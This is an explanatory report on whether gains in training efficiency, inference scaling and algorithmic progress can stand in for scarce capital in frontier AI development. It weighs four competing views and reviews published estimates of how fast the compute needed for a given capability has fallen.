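# Can algorithmic efficiency and inference scaling replace scarce capital in AI progress?

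## How money becomes AI capability

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) improve their models in two broad ways. They use more computation, which takes more chips and therefore more money, or they find methods that get better results from the same amount of computation. During the 2020s they have done both at once, so it is hard to tell how much either would have improved the models alone.

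A developer that lacks the money to buy more chips could still train its models more efficiently, train its existing models further, let a model work longer on each answer, get more work out of its existing chips, or train a cheap model on the output of an expensive one. All of these methods need some chips too, which is why economists and AI researchers disagree about how much capital these methods could replace.

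### From a dollar to a calculation

Capital spending is money a company puts into assets it will use for years, such as chips and data centres (the buildings that house, power and cool the chips). It excludes running costs such as electricity and salaries. For 2026, Amazon expects about $220 billion of capital spending, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total of these forecasts at $720–740 billion. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent that quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud-computing arm, AWS, which also rents out ordinary computing.

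Google reports that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure that quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The rest went to data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. The servers hold AI chips, specialised processors that cost tens of thousands of dollars each and remain in short supply, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI.

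OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent nearly all of this hardware from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The cloud companies' capital spending thus becomes a running cost for the developers, and a shortage of capital at a cloud company can affect a developer as well as a shortage of its own.

The developer's rent buys compute, an amount of calculation measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that make up a model's work. The standard reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 7 × 10^18 an hour. A chip spends part of its time waiting for data, and the share of its peak that does useful work is called utilisation. If utilisation is 40% and an hour costs $2, a little under the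 usual one-year rental price in 2024, a dollar buys about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP and a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million. Newer chips and other contracts would change the figure.

### Four uses of compute

A developer can use its compute in four ways. The first is to run experiments, in which researchers try out a new model design or mix of training data, usually in runs far smaller than the final one, and keep what works.

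The next stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers track the quality of the resulting base model by its pretraining loss, which is its average error in predicting text held back from training; lower is better. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as a measure of how well the base model compresses the information in text, and says it does not depend on the stage of training that follows.

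That stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model produces attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the training process adjusts the model to favour attempts like those that scored well. Kaplan credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Much of the compute in RL goes into producing the attempts, so the cost of training a model includes the cost of running it.

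The fourth use is inference, which means running a trained model. Every answer to a customer requires it. Developers can also use more inference per answer by letting the model reason at length or make many attempts and choose among them. This is called inference scaling. It improves results without changing the model, but the developer pays for the extra inference on every question.

Of the four, only inference for customers brings in revenue directly. The other three are bets on the next model. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference, a split of roughly 60 to 40. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the company's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, more than in all of 2025.

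The split matters for a developer short of money because many of its chips can serve more than one use. A company with a fixed number of chips can still enlarge its next training run by taking compute away from experiments or customers, but this slows research or loses sales.

### What scarce capital means for a developer

Capital becomes scarce when lenders charge higher interest, when investors put in less equity (money in exchange for part-ownership), or when cloud companies build less and have less to rent out. The first effect is that AI companies add fewer new chips, while the machines already running stay on. OpenAI, for example, reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, so its chips stay in its fleet for years.

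As of late 2026, Amazon and Google both expect to spend more in 2027 than in 2026, but the big spenders have less cash to spare. Free cash flow, the cash left over from a company's operations after capital spending, came to $62 billion for the four biggest over the latest twelve months, by Fitzgerald's count. That was 70% less than a year before, and in the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of these four and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in that same quarter. Once that happens, the companies have to draw on savings, lenders or shareholders to keep building at the same rate. Savings can run out, and lenders and shareholders can refuse to provide more.

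Epoch AI estimated that in May 2026 the world had AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s. It found in October that the computing power chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The capacity to run agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in one year while compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

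The 2.5-fold rate describes the chips added each year, not the total stock. If additions have grown 2.5-fold a year for some time, the latest year's chips make up about 60% of everything installed, or 12 million of a stock of 20 million. If buyers then ordered the same 12 million every year, the stock would still grow by 60% in the first year, 38% in the second and 27% in the third, if no chips retire. Flat spending would therefore slow the growth of compute sharply, but compute would stop growing only if orders collapsed.

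A single developer has more room to increase its compute than the world as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, across research, training and inference. A well-funded company could keep growing for a while by outbidding other users for existing chips, which would leave those users with less compute.

### Effective compute

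To put more chips and better methods on one scale, researchers use a quantity called effective compute. Epoch AI defines it as the gain in efficiency multiplied by the compute used in training:

E = A × C

Here C is physical compute, the FLOP that a training run uses. A is training efficiency, the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen since a base year. Growth in A is usually called algorithmic progress, although better training data also contributes to it. If base-year methods needed 10^25 FLOP to reach some level of capability and today's methods need 10^24, then A is 10. As an example of such gains, OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with about as much compute as its much older GPT-3, but the newer model scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

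Capability tends to rise in similar steps each time effective compute multiplies by the same factor, so it makes sense to measure growth on a logarithmic scale. On that scale the product turns into a sum:

ln E = ln A + ln C

Suppose compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold. Effective compute then grows 12-fold. Now freeze compute. Effective compute still grows 3-fold a year, and on the log scale the new rate is

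ln 3 / ln 12 = 1.10 / 2.48 ≈ 0.44

or about 44% of the old one. Put in terms of time, the progress of one year would take about two years and three months. If compute slowed to 1.6-fold a year instead of stopping, as in the first year of flat orders above, the result would be ln 4.8 / ln 12, or 63%.

The inputs are round numbers for illustration. More seriously, the calculation assumes that efficiency grows 3-fold a year whatever happens to compute, which is the assumption in dispute. Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which use compute. Some methods also save more in large training runs than in small ones, so part of the measured growth in A may come from the growth in C. If freezing compute also cut efficiency growth to 1.5-fold a year, the remaining rate would be ln 1.5 / ln 12, about 16%. Most of the disagreement about scarce capital is over the true percentage,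 which could be between 16% and 44% or outside that range.

The formula also leaves out any improvement that a developer gets by using more inference compute on each answer, because it counts only training compute.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two inputs substitutes when one can readily replace the other, and complements when each is useful only with the other. Most pairs fall somewhere in between. The elasticity of substitution measures where a pair falls, as the percentage by which the ratio of the two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%, with output held constant.

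If the price of compute doubles while wages stay the same, a laboratory's response depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. In the table, this elasticity stays constant over the whole price change.

| Elasticity of substitution | Compute per researcher | Spending on compute per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | doubles |
| 0.5 | falls by 29% | rises by 41% |
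| 1 | halves | unchanged |
| 2 | falls by three quarters | halves |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is above 1, a rise in the price of one input leads the laboratory to substitute so much of the other that the more expensive input takes a smaller share of the budget. If the elasticity is below 1, that share grows. When compute is fixed and the number of researchers grows without limit, output can keep growing if the elasticity is above 1, but approaches a ceiling if it is below 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, for example, if the two inputs start out equally important, an infinite supply of researchers could at most double output.

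*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, which is the boundary case. It models progress in methods as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI. Doubling labour with compute fixed then raises the rate of progress by 46%. More labour can raise the rate without limit, but each doubling of the rate takes about three and a half times as much labour. Tadepalli also writes that each input is only as useful as the other allows. Taken literally, that describes much stricter complements than the equation does, and an elasticity below 1 would be far worse for a laboratory that cannot buy chips.

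In the formula E = A × C, doubling efficiency (A) has the same effect as doubling compute (C). But nobody can buy efficiency directly, and researchers have to produce it with labour, data and more compute. Whether efficiency can replace capital therefore depends on how well they could keep improving it if the stock of computing hardware stopped growing.

### Matching, catching up and moving the frontier

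Claims that AI has become cheaper often conflate achievements that have different consequences. The easiest is matching an existing capability for less money. The compute needed to do this falls over time, a trend known as catch-up progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it falls about sixfold a year.

Catching up with the leader is harder, because the leader keeps improving. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, became famous for seeming to catch up with less training compute than OpenAI used. A more recent example is GLM-5.3, from another Chinese company, Z.ai. According to Epoch AI, it was the strongest open-weight model (one that anybody can download) at computer-security tasks in October 2026, and it matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

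The frontier is the highest capability that any AI model has reached at a given time. A single test cannot track it indefinitely, because once the best models score near 100%, the test can no longer tell them apart. Ho and colleagues therefore combined about 40 tests into one scale. They used a statistical model to find the capability number for each AI model and the difficulty of each test that best fit the scores, much as chess ratings do for players and puzzles. Epoch AI maintains a public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the index's record in November 2026 with a score of 174. A single number can hide that a model is strong at mathematics but weak at office work, or that its developer tuned it to the tests.

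Efficiency gains can deliver some of the three achievements without the others, even when everybody has the same methods. In a simple example, a follower has one-ninth of the leader's compute, neither buys another chip, and efficiency grows 3-fold a year for both. After two years the follower matches what the leader could do at the start, with a ninth of the compute. It is still two years behind, because the leader has used the same methods. To close the gap, the follower would need something the leader lacks, or a way to learn from the leader's models. The frontier has also moved, by a factor of nine in effective compute, but only because the example assumes that efficiency keeps growing at its old rate without new chips.

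## Four views on whether efficiency can replace capital

Researchers disagree about whether efficiency would keep growing at the same rate if developers stopped adding chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes AI progress as "dominated by scale". Kaplan instead credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capability, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. Both claims could be true if much of the gain that Kaplan credits to algorithms depended on larger computing budgets.

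Four views are common: that ideas alone can sustain progress, that efficiency gains come from compute, that only followers can economise, not leaders, and that cheaper AI leads to more spending. They concern slightly different questions, so one person can hold several.

### Ideas can carry progress

The boldest argument for replacing capital with efficiency runs as follows.

1. Better methods account for most of the recent growth in capability.
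2. AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces those methods.
3. When software becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more AI researchers, so research effort can grow while hardware stays fixed.
4. Each doubling of research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software.

Therefore capability can keep rising, and may even accelerate, without new chips.

Kaplan endorses the premise about better methods. On AI's role in research, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, though the amount of code is a poor measure of how many useful methods they found. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects that progress may speed up as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs do not get much larger, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*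 (2026).

The rest of the argument comes from economists and forecasters who study what they call a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software so fast that capability shoots upward on roughly constant hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that in many models the outcome depends on one number:

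r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, each round of efficiency gains is larger than the last. With an r of 1.2, for example, doubling the research inputs multiplies efficiency by about 2.3, which lets the same chips run 2.3 times as many AI researchers in the next round. If r is below 1, progress continues, but each gain is smaller than the one before. With an r of 0.7, the same doubling multiplies efficiency by only 1.6.

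Davidson concedes that past data make r look too high, because developers were enlarging their training runs while they measured the gains from new methods. Davidson thinks the error is small, since companies probably compare each model with a recent one that used only a few times less compute. This is a guess about company records, and Davidson asks companies to publish the figures.

A developer short of money could replace some capital without an r above 1, as long as efficiency kept growing at a useful fraction of its old rate. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) supports a similarly modest claim. It separates methods that help mainly at high compute from methods that work at any scale, and concludes that hardware limits may slow progress but cannot prevent every gain from better algorithms.

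Some writers go further and argue that scarcity itself leads to new ideas. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggests that American restrictions on chip sales to China may be speeding up Chinese AI, because engineers there are finding ways to use limited compute more efficiently. If so, a shortage of capital would partly correct itself. But engineers at companies with plenty of chips also have a reason to save compute, because they can use what they save to build a better model.

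Kaplan and McCandlish both still call compute essential to AI research, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource. Neither says that a laboratory could do without more chips. Anthropic similarly says that, "given enough compute", the trend points toward AI systems that could design their own successors.

Davidson proposes a test that could provide the strongest evidence against this view. A developer would train a model using its newest methods but only as much compute as it used a year earlier, then estimate how much compute the older methods would have needed to match the result. If most of the newer methods' advantage disappeared at the old scale, past efficiency gains would be weak evidence of what ideas can achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

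### Efficiency is a product of compute

Many researchers doubt that laboratories would have found the same methods, or gained as much from them, with less compute.

1. Researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work, and experiments use compute.
2. Many of the most valuable methods save little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones.
3. Additional researchers, human or AI, cannot make up for missing experiments.

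Therefore efficiency grows because compute grows, and a slowdown in compute slows both terms of the formula E = A × C.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, accepts the point about experiments and concludes that restricting compute may slow algorithmic progress. The claim about large runs comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper by the research group MIT FutureTech. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the paper argues that a handful of methods whose benefit grows with scale account for the vast majority of apparent progress in pretraining efficiency. As developers enlarged their training runs, these old methods produced larger gains, which observers mistook for a steady supply of new inventions.

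These mechanisms are separate, and a shortage of capital could trigger one without the other. If a developer keeps its largest training run at the same size but runs more experiments, it can continue to discover methods, though it loses the extra benefit of larger runs. Diverting money from experiments to one very large run would instead help it get more from the methods it already has, but it would find fewer new ones.

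*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) turns the argument about experiments into a forecast. It measures capability by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. In its model, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to that of experimental compute, and the growth rate of capability is therefore proportional to that of total compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of capability also halves.

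The constant that links efficiency to experimental compute in this model is, like Davidson's r, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. In models of a software intelligence explosion, those inputs include AI researchers, whose number rises as software improves, so the process can feed itself. Whitfill and colleagues count only experimental compute, which somebody has to buy. They acknowledge that this choice rules out an explosion driven by software alone, so their forecast is not evidence against one.

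Tadepalli takes a middle position, using an equation in which both labour and compute matter. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, attributes 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half after accounting for the research compute that Anthropic would have added to keep its faster researchers supplied.

Barnett catalogued 36 innovations that went into two well-known models and concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow innovation dramatically. Barnett accepts that experiments matter, but doubts that they matter enough to make such caps effective.

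Forethought raises the possibility that larger training runs bring new kinds of methods within reach. If so, past discoveries are a poor guide to how many remain, and an intelligence explosion that began after a further build-up of compute might produce far more than the historical record suggests. This does not help a developer that is short of capital now, because someone has to pay for the extra compute before those methods can be discovered.

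The clearest counterexample would be a laboratory whose efficiency kept growing as fast as before while its research compute stayed flat for a year or two. The laboratory would have to find the methods itself, because if it took them from competitors whose compute was still growing, its progress would depend on their compute.

### Followers can economise, leaders cannot

A company that copies an existing capability has advantages over the first company to reach it. It knows the capability is possible, it can often learn which methods work, and those methods have since become cheaper. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, centred his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* on this point. DeepSeek had just released V3, a base model, and R1, a version with additional reinforcement learning, and many commentators had concluded that leading AI no longer needed large numbers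 of chips.

Amodei's argument against them has these steps.

1. With a given set of methods, spending more on training produces steadily better results.
2. New methods keep lowering the cost of any given result, for the leader as well as for followers.
3. A follower can therefore reach last year's level for a fraction of last year's price, while the leader applies the same savings to a larger budget and stays ahead.
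4. Capabilities that nobody has reached yet will take more chips and money than any model has used so far.

Therefore a shortage of chips leaves a company able to follow at a distance but not to lead.

Amodei uses the term "compute multiplier" to explain how better methods affect costs. In an invented example, a $10 million model solves 40% of important coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%. An innovation with a multiplier of 2 would halve both costs. Frontier companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and occasionally one of about 10. Amodei guessed that these improvements together lowered the cost of a given result about fourfold a year.

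Amodei used this rate to argue that DeepSeek's savings were not unusual. The American models that people compared with V3 were up to a year old, so the trend alone would have produced a fourfold saving. V3 was also somewhat weaker, which Amodei estimated was worth another factor of two in training cost. An eightfold saving would therefore have matched the trend. DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million on V3's training run, and eight times that is $48 million. Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model in the comparison, had cost "a few $10M's", which puts DeepSeek roughly on the trend or a little short of it.

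The comparison uses only the cost of a training run. Allen, a policy analyst who testified to the US Congress about DeepSeek, pointed out that the reported cost leaves out hundreds of earlier experiments. Amodei cited press reports that DeepSeek owned 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion, and guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American developers had. If so, DeepSeek was never very short of chips, and its success is little evidence of what a company could do with far fewer. Amodei used the same reasoning to answer the idea that scarcity breeds innovation, arguing that export controls were not the main reason DeepSeek's engineers innovated.

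R1 seemed harder to explain because it matched OpenAI's o1, which was only a few months old. Amodei argued that developers had only just begun to spend money on reinforcement learning, so an extra million dollars bought a large improvement and several companies could produce comparable models for a while. He expected this to end quickly as spending rose. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

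Amodei runs one of DeepSeek's competitors and wrote the essay to defend export controls. Several of its key numbers are his own guesses. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, agreed on the main point. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) reports that Liang named "the embargo on high-end chips" as the company's primary constraint, and adds that American companies can run far more experiments because they have more chips.

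The gap between followers and leaders is easier to check. Amodei judged DeepSeek V3 to be close in performance to American models seven to ten months older. In October 2026, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models by six to seven months on computer-security tasks. On this narrow comparison, followers have not overtaken the leaders or fallen further behind, even though the leaders have greatly increased their spending.

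Estimates vary widely on how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Ho and colleagues found a drop of about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated 16- to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on LessWrong objected that this result depends heavily on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute, so later developers could save a great deal just by being less wasteful. A follower's savings therefore depend partly on how inefficient the leader was.

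This view would be hard to defend if a developer with far less total compute than its competitors advanced the frontier without training on their models' output. A low price for the final training run would not refute it, because the developer might have spent heavily on research first.

### Cheaper AI draws in more spending

The remaining view, from an essay by Epoch AI, is that more efficient models would increase demand for AI chips because of what companies do with the savings. After R1 appeared, many commentators predicted that demand would fall.

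1. Better methods raise the capability that a large training run will reach, which makes large runs more attractive. The essay calls this the performance effect.
2. Better methods also make AI services cheaper and better, and customers respond by using AI in place of other things they pay for, above all human labour. This is the substitution effect.
3. AI is still far from exhausting its uses, so new capabilities keep opening new markets.

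Therefore algorithmic progress raises total spending on compute.

Whether the substitution effect is strong enough depends on another elasticity of substitution, between AI and everything else people buy. Cheaper AI takes a larger share of spending if this elasticity is above 1 and a smaller share if it is below 1. Epoch AI expects the elasticity to stay above 1 as long as progress leads to systems that can do a large share of human work.

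Amodei makes the same prediction about developers. Smarter models are so valuable, he argues, that companies put every saving into training a better one, limited only by their financial resources. Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* likewise argues that more developers will be able to train powerful models over time, but that the same efficiencies ultimately feed into the next generation of compute-intensive models. Recent spending fits this pattern. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, which describes itself as unusually efficient, has been increasing its compute spending about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

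The argument is more about how much companies want to spend than how much they can raise. In a credit squeeze, a developer that has become twice as efficient may have a good use for another $10 billion and still fail to find a lender. Efficiency helps it get funding only if it makes investors more willing to provide the money, for example by raising profits.

Epoch AI says its argument would fail if AI stopped improving at roughly the level of a chatbot, or if almost everyone already had as much of it as they could use. In either case, better methods would mainly make the same services cheaper. A lasting fall in spending on compute while efficiency was still rising and money was easy to raise would be strong evidence against the argument. A fall caused by lenders' caution would not be evidence for or against it.

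### Which views fit together

Better methods could have produced most of the recent gains even if efficiency and spending rise together, and Anthropic is an example of both. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. At 2024 rental prices, that much compute costs about $70 million, less than 1% of what the company spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone. The largest models may have used more, as Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, but even a run ten times as large would cost only about 7% of that quarter's spending. The rest of the spending pays for customers' inference, experiments and other training. Small training runs therefore don't prove that the company could have made the same progress with a small budget.

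People who think that efficiency is a product of compute can also accept that followers spend less than the leader. The leader pays for experiments, including the failures, and followers learn from the results. On this view, followers rely on the leader's capital rather than replacing capital with ideas, and their savings would shrink if the leader stopped spending.

The real disagreement is about what would happen if nobody could add chips. People who believe in a software intelligence explosion expect the frontier to keep advancing, while those who consider experimental compute the only important input do not. Amodei's argument is also in tension with a later statement by Kaplan, reported by 机器之心, that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. The two are compatible if most of the millions of chips in Amodei's forecast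 go to research and inference, but not if Kaplan meant that a poor company could lead.

The table sets out what would follow from each view if the world's AI compute stopped growing.

| View | Matching an old capability | Catching up with the leader | Moving the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas can carry progress | Keeps getting cheaper | Depends on who finds the better methods | Continues, perhaps faster |
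| Efficiency is a product of compute | Gets cheaper more slowly | Easier, because the leader slows down | Slows sharply |
| Followers can economise, leaders cannot | Keeps getting cheaper for a time | Easier, because the leader slows down | Slows sharply |
| Cheaper AI draws in more spending | No direct prediction | Depends on who can outbid the others for chips | No direct prediction |

The middle two rows are nearly the same because both groups expect a general freeze to hurt the leader most. They would differ more if only one developer ran short. Amodei would expect that developer to keep following at a distance by using methods others had found. Whitfill and colleagues model a developer's progress as a function of its own compute, so their forecast doesn't cover a company that borrows its methods from others.

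### The questions that divide them

Better data could settle much of this disagreement. Six factual questions matter most.

1. How much of the measured growth in efficiency would remain if training runs had stayed the same size? Davidson expects most of it to remain, while the MIT FutureTech thesis implies that much of it would vanish.
2. If a laboratory has plenty of AI researchers but no additional compute for experiments, how much does its rate of discovery fall?
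3. Are reinforcement learning and longer reasoning still cheap to improve, as Amodei thought they were in early 2025, or do further gains now take budgets that only the leaders have?
4. How much of a follower's saving comes from methods it could have found alone, and how much from the leader's published research, mistakes and model outputs?
5. Has any developer moved the frontier while its total compute, including research and inference, stayed flat?
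6. When the price of a given level of AI falls, does total spending on compute rise, and does it still rise when investors become cautious?

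## Do gains in training efficiency depend on scale?

Davidson and the MIT FutureTech researchers disagree about how much training efficiency would have improved if training runs had stayed the same size. The usual estimates cannot settle this because they combine gains from new inventions with gains from older ones that work better in larger runs.

The gain from a new method is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Performance can mean benchmark scores or pretraining loss. Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Most estimates of these gains come from statistics on existing models, because training large models with obsolete methods just for comparison would be expensive.

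### Estimates from existing models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a standard formula for pretraining loss:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that no model can avoid. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. A bigger model shrinks the second term, and more text shrinks the third. The researchers modeled both terms as shrinking by a fixed percentage each year, as if the model and the text had grown. The best fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

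At that pace, better methods would have raised training efficiency by a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023. This figure is an extrapolation, as the researchers did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. They warned that recent methods might bring little or no benefit in much smaller models. They also assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. According to Epoch AI, Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

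The Rosetta Stone paper of 2025 replaced loss with a capability score that combines many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues described each model by a straight line:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

The slope k measures the benefit of extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share their methods and data and differ mainly in size. The average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This result depends heavily on the slope. Llama 2 alone would give a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues assumed that new methods raise b but do not change k, because they had too little data to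 test whether the slope changes.

The 16- to 60-fold estimate from MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) measures catch-up progress. For each of several capability levels, its author plotted the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. In an average that gives more weight to the levels the author trusted most, it falls almost 60-fold a year. Some of the individual lines are plainly unreliable, including one that falls about 30,000-fold a year.

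The objection that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive this result was mostly wrong. When the author removed both, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic conceded the point. The critic still considered the estimate too high, partly because developers tune newer models to the benchmarks. The measure also includes any saving a follower makes by training on another model's output, but leaves out the compute that went into that other model. It is therefore a reasonable guide to how much less compute followers need to match an old capability, but a poor guide to how fast the frontier would advance on fixed compute.

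| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute needed per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Matching a pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold | 2- to 6-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Matching a capability score | about 6-fold | 1- to 50-fold |
| MIRI | Catching up with a benchmark score, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2- to 200-fold, around an overall guess of 20-fold |
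| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including reinforcement learning | about 10-fold | 2- to 50-fold |

### How a gain can grow with compute

If a new method cuts the compute needed for every level of performance by the same factor, its curve of performance against log compute runs parallel to the old one, and the gain is the same in small and large runs. If the new curve is steeper, the gain grows with scale. For example, suppose two methods both reach some starting level with 10^15 FLOP, but reaching the next level takes 10 times as much compute with the old method and 5 times as much with the new one. The new method then has no advantage at the starting level but needs half as much compute as the old one at the next.

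| Levels above the start | Old method (FLOP) | New method (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^15 | 10^15 | 1 |
| 1 | 10^16 | 5 × 10^15 | 2 |
| 2 | 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^16 | 4 |
| 5 | 10^20 | 3.1 × 10^18 | 32 |
| 10 | 10^25 | 9.8 × 10^21 | 1,024 |

A researcher who tested the new method in the smallest training runs would find it useless or mildly helpful. If developers adopted it anyway and enlarged their training runs every year, its advantage over the old method would grow every year, even if nobody invented anything else. Once the runs stopped growing, the advantage would stay at the level it had reached.

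### The MIT FutureTech experiments

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold figure. They used ablation, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one, on a small Transformer, the type of model behind nearly all current language models. They then measured how much compute each version took to reach the same loss.

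Most of the components made little difference. Moving the step that keeps a model's internal numbers in a stable range improved training efficiency by a factor of 1.87. Replacing SGD, an older rule for adjusting the parameters during training, with AdamW improved it by a factor of 1.67. The factor was 1.44 for a newer way of representing word order and 1.17 for a newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input). It was less than 1.05 for changes to the schedule that controls the speed of learning.

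These gains do not multiply. Four changes that separate a modern Transformer from a 2017-style one had a combined gain of only 1.33, whereas multiplying their separate gains predicted 3.55. The researchers suggest that components work best in the system they were designed for. The modern Transformer had a gain of 7.9 over the LSTM, the leading type of language model before the Transformer, whereas multiplication predicted 21.7. Multiplying 7.9 by published estimates for three things the researchers did not test (2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces) gives a total of about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

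The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, with up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each type:

loss above the unavoidable minimum = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α, which sets how steeply loss falls as compute C grows, was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. At these exponents, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute would multiply its compute advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. In the experiments, that advantage rose from 7.9 times at an easy loss target to 29 times at a harder one. The 2017-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, nearly the same as the modern one, so the components added since then help about equally at every size tested.

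The other change whose benefit grows with scale is in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and others recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. In 2022 the Chinchilla paper found that model size and text should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of the new rule without running an experiment. The two rules work about equally well at 10^20 FLOP, and the new rule's advantage grows in larger runs.

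At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the extrapolated gains are 352-fold from switching from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla rule and 2.6-fold from everything else. Combined by multiplication, they give a total of about 3,360. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of this total on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of 6.5 between this total and 22,000 could come from better data, smaller inventions or errors in the extrapolation.

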